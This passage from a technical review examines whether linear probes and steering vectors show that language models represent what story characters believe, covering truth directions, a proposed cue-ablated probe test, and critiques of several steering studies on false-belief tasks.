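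Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem. In Llama 3 8B, the direction t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data.

The second direction represents whether the claim without "not" is true, since the product τp is 1 whenever it is, as in the first and last rows. The activations therefore carry both a judgement of the bare claim and a judgement of the whole sentence, and the latter reverses the former when "not" is present. This reversal is correct for ordinary negation. Under the flip hypothesis, models also reverse the judgement when they process "does not see". The result doesn't show that they do, but it makes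 the hypothesis more plausible, since models can perform such a reversal and store the outcome where a linear probe can find it.

#### A faulty probe or a fragile representation

Bürger and colleagues attribute the failure to the probe, which hadn't learned a usable truth direction that was present in the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the information itself survives rewording. They altered true and false statements with typing errors, extra punctuation, negation, unusual word order and machine translation. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered set, so a low score couldn't come from a probe that had learned the wrong cue from the original wording.

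They measured how unfamiliar each set was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words. On simple true-or-false statements, all three of their methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, and performance fell as perplexity rose. The decline appeared across ten models and four datasets, but its rate varied widely. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost accuracy fastest and Gemma 3 4B slowest. Statements the models had answered correctly on a benchmark were no more robust than the rest.

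Negation was an exception, leaving the AUC of the small neural network probe unchanged, so Haller and colleagues, like Bürger and colleagues, attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe. Translation into French and Spanish lowered the AUC more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest, whereas Bürger and colleagues' truth direction generalized to German. Translation quality may explain the difference, since a native speaker checked the German translations, while Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation.

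These results mean that a belief probe can fail on reworded text for two reasons. If a probe trained on "does not see" fails on "her back was turned", it may have learned the phrase instead of the belief, or the model may represent the whole story less clearly when the wording is unusual. Training a second probe on the new wording helps to tell these apart, because if it succeeds, the information was there and the first probe missed it. Natural paraphrases like this are hard to produce automatically, so Haller and colleagues didn't test them, and it is unknown how much ordinary rewording weakens the model's representation.

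#### Templates and context

Statements built from templates can make a truth probe look better than it is. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results and criticized their data. Random substitution had produced sentences in that data such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". For OPT-6.7B, the reproduced probe averaged 71% on the templated statements at its best layer. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the probe scored at most 64%, although adjusting the decision threshold raised this to 73%.

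In the same study, a baseline classifier trained on activations from BERT, an older and smaller model, averaged 54% on the templated statements, while one trained on Llama 2 7B reached 83%. Wording that BERT also represents can't account for most of Llama's advantage, so the crude false statements were harder to spot from their wording than the zebra example suggests. A belief study could compare a large model with a small one in the same way. Servedio and colleagues also propose choosing false completions that the model itself finds likely. Likewise, the two possible answers in a belief story should be about equally plausible, such as a box and a drawer rather than fresh and wilted flowers.

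A truth probe trained on isolated statements may also not carry over to stories. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference in activations between supporting and refuting a statement, with and without a relevant passage before it. The two difference vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training shifted them more. A researcher who wants to compare "true in the story" with "true according to Noor" should therefore train both probes on the stories themselves.

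### A cue-ablated test for belief probes

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have swapped "knows", "thinks" and "realizes" in the texts given to a text-only belief probe, although older or less visible work may have done so. Trott and colleagues, among others, changed the last verb of a story but measured the models' answers. Steele and colleagues varied verbs to a limited extent, by giving base models a few worked examples whose verbs and sentence patterns differed from those of the test items. Accuracy didn't fall, so the models weren't copying a rule tied to a particular verb in the examples, but this test also measured answers.

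The missing test needs two groups of texts, one for phrases about perception and one for verbs.

The first group uses stories like Noor's, followed by a neutral query, which is a bare statement such as "The pitcher contains oat milk" with no mental-state verb that could hint at the label. The researcher trains the probe on stories with "sees" and "does not see", then tests it without further training on new stories with the two invented endings from earlier. In one ending Noor has her back turned during the swap, and in the other she watches the swap but does not see a customer leave. All versions of a story must go in the same set, either training or test.

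The second group ends with belief reports, such as "Anna thinks the book is in the box". The training reports follow ordinary writing, where "knows" goes with true beliefs and "thinks" more often with false ones. The stories describe what Anna saw in many ways, so no phrase about perception predicts the label. The test reports use one verb at a time, and half of the beliefs are false. In leave-one-verb-out training, the researcher removes one verb, such as "assumes", from the training data, tests the probe on that verb, and repeats this for each other verb. A last set replaces the verb with an action, as in "Anna looks for the book in the box".

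The table gives the accuracy each of the three hypotheses predicts for an otherwise perfect probe. The cue for the word and flip hypotheses is "does not see" in the first four rows and the verb in the last three.

| Test texts | Label | Word | Flip | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stories with "sees" or "does not see" | mismatch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New stories with "sees" or "does not see" | protagonist | 50% | 100% | 100% |
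| Her back was turned during the swap | protagonist | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| She does not see a customer leave but watches the swap | protagonist | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Every report uses "thinks", half of the beliefs are false | mismatch | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Every report uses a verb left out of training, half are false | mismatch | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Every report uses "looks for", half of the searches are in the wrong place | mismatch | 50% | 50% | 100% |

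The third and fourth rows are the most useful because a flip rule gets every answer wrong there. Real probes are less consistent, but one that scores 80% on familiar wording because of a flip rule should still score about 20% on these rows. A score near 50% would suggest that the new wording had disrupted the probe in some other way.

In the last three rows, any rule that depends only on the verb gives the same answer to every item and is right half the time. These rows can't distinguish the word hypothesis from the flip hypothesis. A score of 100% doesn't establish the perception hypothesis, because a probe could also reach that score if the model compares the location in the report with the book's actual location, regardless of what Anna saw. The evidence for the perception hypothesis therefore comes mainly from the third and fourth rows.

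#### Testing "knows" and "realizes"

"Knows" and "realizes" can't be balanced in this way, since neither fits a false complement, but they can still be used in a one-sided test. If Anna watched Ben move the book to the drawer, then "Anna thinks the book is in the drawer", "Anna knows the book is in the drawer" and "Anna realizes the book is in the drawer" all describe the same true belief, so the mismatch label is "no" for all three. A probe that relies on the verb should predict false belief more often after "thinks" than after the other two, and the difference measures how much the verb affects its predictions.

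The hint of doubt in "thinks" could explain a small difference in the probe's probability, but it wouldn't justify a different answer. The researcher would need to report how often the verb changes the probe's answer, because a shift from 0.4 to 0.6 crosses the 0.5 threshold and so matters more than one from 0.05 to 0.15.

#### Baselines and controls

The verb-only baseline should receive the same training and test items as the probe. If it scores above 50% on a balanced test set, the balancing has failed. For the first group, a second baseline should receive only the sentence about what Noor saw, because a probe could learn "back was turned" as a cue once the phrase appears in training.

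The reality label provides a check on unfamiliar wording, because what is in the pitcher does not depend on whether Noor's back was turned. If the reality probe's accuracy drops as much as the protagonist probe's on the reworded stories, the new wording has probably disturbed the model's reading overall. If only the protagonist probe's accuracy drops, the more likely cause is the model's representation of Noor's view. The researcher should also compare the perplexity of the original and reworded stories.

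People should also read the reworded stories to check the labels. A character with her back turned might still hear the swap or see it in a reflection, and if readers disagree about what Noor believes, the label is unreliable. The number of different stories matters more than the number of items, since a hundred versions of Noor's story are not a hundred independent tests. With 400 independent items, a probe at chance would usually score between 45% and 55%, a range narrow enough to distinguish the predictions in the table.

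A probe could still score high on all seven rows by using a flip rule that includes "back was turned" in its list of cues. To test for this, researchers can leave whole kinds of rewording out of training. For example, they could train on sentences about where a character is looking and test on sentences about closed doors, sleep, or a trip to another town. Each new kind that the probe handles correctly makes a list of phrases a less likely explanation.

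## Interventions on the activations

A probe that passed every test in the previous section would show that a model's activations carry information about belief, but not that the model uses this information to answer. Researchers test this by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the answers change. The answers often change, sometimes by a large amount. But adding a vector to the activations can change a model's answers about beliefs just by making it favour one kind of answer, without helping it to track what anyone believes.

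### Why decoding does not show use

A model can carry information that plays no part in its answer. Steele and colleagues found a likely case in texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained a linear probe on the activations at the two colour words to tell whether each word came from a clause stating a belief or a fact. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe was right every time in layers 1 to 28. Yet the part of the activations that controlled which colour the model named worked the same way for beliefs and facts. Wording alone could explain the probe's perfect score, since one colour follows "believes" and the other follows "in reality".

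Steering tests more directly whether the model uses the information a probe detects. The researcher replaces the activations h at one layer and token with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the answers change as predicted, and a random vector of the same size has no such effect, the later layers respond to the direction v. A failed attempt is less informative, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

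### Bias or tracking

The stories in these experiments come in pairs that differ in whether the character sees a change, such as the swap of Noor's milk. A character who misses the change still believes the old state holds. A vector that makes the model name the old state more often, regardless of what the character saw, raises accuracy on false beliefs and lowers it on true ones. If a vector improves how well the model tracks beliefs, the share of pairs with both answers correct should rise.

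That share can also rise without any improvement in tracking. Suppose a model's log-odds of the old state over the new are −1 when the character missed the change and −3 when the character saw it. The model answers with the new state both times, which is correct only when the character saw the change. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds in both versions gives +1 and −1, so both answers are now correct. The gap between the versions is still 2, whereas better tracking would widen it. The vector has only removed a bias toward the new state that kept the existing gap from changing the answer.

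The judgements below about bias and tracking are inferences from the published results, not conclusions that the researchers drew themselves.

### A vector for "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues derived their steering vector from the difference between passages ending with "thinks the book is in the" and passages ending with "goes to get the book from the". Many models tend to favour the old location after "thinks". The researchers chose OLMo 2 7B Instruct because its accuracy differed sharply between the two endings.

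For each scenario, they subtracted the activations at the last token of the "goes to get" version from those of the "thinks" version. They built the vector from these differences in 11 scenarios and applied it to the twelfth, repeating this for each scenario, so the vector never contained information about the scenario it was tested on. They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the strongest effects at layers 10 to 12.

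| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | little effect | accuracy rises |

Most of this table is consistent with a pure bias towards the old location. The two passages in each pair describe the same events, so the subtraction removes most of the information about what the character saw. The vector then shifts the answer towards the old location in every story, which raises accuracy on false beliefs and lowers it on true ones.

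The exception is the third row, where adding the vector should have left the already high accuracy unchanged. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that adding a "thinks" signal to a passage that already contains "thinks" may be disruptive. They counted the more probable of the two locations as the answer, so some answers must have switched to the new location. A simple push towards the old location can't explain that switch.

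Their abstract describes the vector as the "causal driver" of the models' behaviour on the task. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that this direction can influence one model's answers. They compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, not with a model steered by a random vector or a vector from another pair of phrases. The endings also differ in more than the verb, since one has "is in" just before the last token and the other has "from".

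Kouwenhoven and colleagues mention the restriction to two verbs and evidence that models can detect steering. They suggest asking factual questions about the stories to check whether the vector disrupts the model's reading in general.

The result matters because a mismatch probe could learn a similar direction if "thinks" tended to appear with false beliefs in its training texts. Steering along the probe's weights would then change the model's answers about beliefs. A researcher might think this confirmed that the probe had found a representation of false belief, when the experiment had shown only that the model responds to the word "thinks".

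### Steering with a probe's own direction

Zhu and colleagues steered models with the weights of their belief probes. In Mistral-7B, they chose the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generated its answer, they added ασθ to each head's output, where θ is the probe's direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is the strength. The model chose between two options, such as "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" and the same sentence with almond milk.

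| Model | Direction | True beliefs | False beliefs | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | away from "true in reality" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | "true for the protagonist, false in reality" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
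| DeepSeek-7B | random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B | "true for the protagonist, false in reality" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Removing a bias would produce nearly the same figures as better tracking, so the rise from 31% to 58% in Mistral is not clear evidence of better tracking. In the false-belief stories, the correct answer is the old state. Steering raised the odds of that answer from 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49, to 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94, which is 3.9 times as high. If steering also multiplied the odds of the old state by 3.9 in the true-belief stories, accuracy there would fall from 95% to 83%. The measured accuracy was 85%, and a two-point difference means little with 100 stories in each condition.

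The unsteered model therefore already distinguished the two endings, but its bias towards the actual state of the world was so strong that the distinction rarely changed its answer. The results for the other directions fit this explanation. Steering away from "true in reality" produced about half of the gain on false beliefs, while steering towards "true for the protagonist" produced none. Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong signals about reality overpowered the protagonist direction.

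The direction that worked comes from the four-way probe, which could classify correctly by combining "false in the story" with "contains 'does not'". Moving the activations in that direction would reduce the model's bias towards reality and imitate the wording of a false-belief story, and neither effect requires the model to represent Noor's belief.

Zhu and colleagues also print the answers that changed. Steering corrected 33 of 100 answers about false beliefs and made none incorrect, but it made 10 answers about true beliefs incorrect and corrected none. In 13 of the 33 corrected answers, the unsteered model had already written out the right belief after the wrong letter, so steering corrected only its choice of letter. For example, when asked about a fisherman who hasn't noticed a storm, the unsteered model chose the letter for "there is a storm approaching" but then wrote "Kofi believes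 the weather is perfect for sailing (but he is wrong)".

Some of the losses are also less serious than they look. In Noor's true-belief story, the steered model gave the correct letter but was marked wrong because it followed the letter with a comment instead of the answer's text. The real loss on true beliefs is therefore somewhat smaller than 10 points, so steering could still have modestly improved tracking.

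Steering DeepSeek raised its accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points but lowered it on true beliefs by 10, and the share of pairs with both answers correct barely changed. Average accuracy still improved because the share of pairs with both answers wrong fell from 17% to 1%.

#### Transfer to other tasks

Zhu and colleagues then applied the same direction to Backward Belief and to another BigToM task, Forward Action, in which the model predicts what the character will do. In Forward Action, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on false beliefs and fell two points on true beliefs. The share of pairs with both correct rose from 26% to 33%. In Backward Belief, its accuracy rose 16 points on false beliefs and fell 18 on true beliefs, while the share of pairs with both correct rose from 16% to 22%. Random directions had little effect in either task.

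On the ToMi stories, the direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, but its overall accuracy only from 66.0% to 67.9%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and grammar hardly changed.

Zhu and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the directions are general representations of belief. A general preference for the earlier state would also transfer, because in all these tasks a character who missed a change believes the earlier state still holds and acts on it. The near-even exchange in Backward Belief fits such a preference better than it fits improved tracking.

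### Larger gains with a different vector

Bortoletto and colleagues obtained much larger improvements with contrastive activation addition, which doesn't need a probe. For each training story p, they compared the activations for a positive completion c₊ with those for a negative completion c₋ and averaged the differences:

v = average of [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)].

The steering vectors were computed on Forward Belief stories and added to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. The table shows the share of pairs with both answers correct, before and after steering.

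| Model | Forward Belief | Forward Action | Backward Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% | 44% → 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55% → 57% | 37% → 53% | 55% → 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35% → 66% | 37% → 55% | 33% → 59% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47% → 91% | 38% → 54% | 31% → 87% |
| Llama-2-70B | 78% → 95% | 48% → 73% | 32% → 83% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56% → 89% | 52% → 60% | 52% → 80% |

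For Llama-2-13B-chat on Forward Belief, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. A uniform push towards the old or the new state can't produce both gains, because it would lower one of the two accuracies. Steering with probe directions, as Zhu and colleagues did, only raised the share of cases where the same model got both beliefs right from 47% to 59%.

Scores in the mid-50s are much weaker evidence. Before steering, Llama-2-7B scored 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three tasks. A model that always chose the same letter could produce this pattern. In one story from Zhu and colleagues, a monkey eats a farmer's mangoes. Option a is correct whether or not the farmer sees this, because the options swap places between the two versions. If Bortoletto and colleagues used the same order, a model that always answers "a" would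 get both versions of a story right or both wrong.

A score of 54% recurs so often after steering that it is probably the score for always choosing the other letter. None of the steered Pythia models exceeded 61% on both together, so their gains may reflect little more than a switch to the other letter. The same doubt applies to the 54% that Llama-2-13B-chat reached on Forward Action, but not to its 91% and 87% on the other tasks.

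#### What the vector might strengthen

The large gains are consistent with the model making better use of the story's ending, but they don't show that the vector represents belief. Because accuracy rose in both conditions, the positive completions were probably the correct answers, though the paper's description is ambiguous. A vector built by subtracting wrong answers from right ones might help the model choose the right option in any reading test. Bortoletto and colleagues report no results from a random vector or unrelated tests that would rule this out.

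The experiments include BigToM's control stories, in which the event leaves the original state unchanged. But the printed control scores are identical to the true-belief scores for all 12 models, with and without steering. The table probably repeats the true-belief scores by mistake, in which case it provides no independent check.

The intervention's strength and layer also vary between scores for the same model. For Llama-2-70B on Forward Belief, the true-belief score comes from layer 16 and the false-belief score from layer 19. If the researchers chose these settings using the test stories, the reported gains are somewhat inflated. The Llama-2-13B-chat result on Forward Belief avoids part of this problem because all three scores come from layer 12 at the same strength.

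Forward Belief stories contain "sees" or "does not see", so a vector that strengthened a flip rule based on those words would raise accuracy in both conditions. Backward Belief stories end with an action instead, so the transfer to that task is evidence against such a rule. The transfer is still consistent with a vector that favours correct options in general, which should work on both tasks.

### A shared slot for beliefs and facts

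Steele and colleagues asked how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts when a text contains both. These texts, and those in which the model has to infer a belief, mention two colours in random order, so the model can't succeed by copying the only colour or repeating the last one. Texts that only state a belief mention one colour.

One test changed only the text, swapping the names in "Carol sees Anna but not Ben", where Anna and Ben have painted a cup different colours. A detector for "sees", "not" or "thinks" would treat both versions alike because they contain the same words. But the answer about what Carol thinks switched to the other painter's colour in 99% of 200 cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When the text stated Carol's belief outright, adding a clause about what she saw left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Mistral.

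#### Finding the part that controls the answer

The researchers used distributed alignment search to intervene on the activations. The method starts with two texts, one in which Anna believes the cup is blue and another in which she believes it is red. It searches for a small set of directions such that copying the activations along them from the model's run on the second text into its run on the first changes the answer from "blue" to "red". The researchers tested these directions on new items and compared them with random directions.

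Directions that controlled stated beliefs also controlled beliefs the model had to infer from what a character saw, and vice versa. In the base models, the transferred effect was 74% to 97% as large as the original. Directions found with questions about belief also changed answers about reality, with average transfer between 87% and 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 7B. Steele and colleagues conclude that these directions form a general slot for a value such as "blue" that does not mark whether the value is a belief or a fact.

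The researchers found the distinction between belief and reality at the last token of the question. Suppose a text describes a red cup that Anna believes is blue. Given the neutral prompt "The cup is", models usually answer "red". The researchers copied in a small component of the activations from another text, in which someone believes a hat is green. The answer changed to "blue", the colour in Anna's belief, in every case and in all three model families. It did not change to "green", as it would have if the component carried a colour. A component taken from a statement about reality had the opposite effect, switching an answer about belief to the true colour. The researchers call these components routers, because they select which of the two values the model outputs.

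Copying activations can create effects that don't occur in an ordinary run, so Steele and colleagues also removed the routers without copying anything in. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about belief from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, though its accuracy was lower to begin with. This is good evidence that these two models use the routers in ordinary runs.

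#### What wording alone would not explain

These results support a mechanism in which the model has linked each colour to the belief or the fact it belongs to, and the router selects between them. A single-word detector or a fixed bias would not be enough. The colours vary from text to text, so a constant push towards one word could not produce the colour in Anna's belief every time.

It is harder to exclude a flip rule, "name the colour that is not the real one", which also gives "blue" when the text has only two colours. In the simplest version of this rule, the model starts from the real colour and reverses it for questions about belief, so answers about reality should not need their own router. But those answers collapsed when the researchers removed their router, which counts against this version. Texts with a third, irrelevant colour would test the flip rule more directly.

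The routers still respond to wording, which is appropriate when the wording states what the question is about. A router trained with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it isn't tied to one verb. However, all three expressions are non-factive, and the test covered only one model. For inferred beliefs, the swapped names show that the model combines who saw whom with who painted what. But a model could pass that test without a general grasp of perception, by using a rule that picks the colour linked to the person named after "sees".

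In one of the study's controls, copying a belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models. The paper attributes this to a slight mismatch between the copied activations and those the model normally produces. The study also uses only a few sentence patterns, so the mechanism may work differently in longer stories.

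The routers distinguish questions about belief from questions about reality, which is different from distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. In the texts that contain both a belief and a fact, Anna is always wrong. A probe that detected the belief router would identify a question about what Anna thinks, but it would give the same output if her belief were true.
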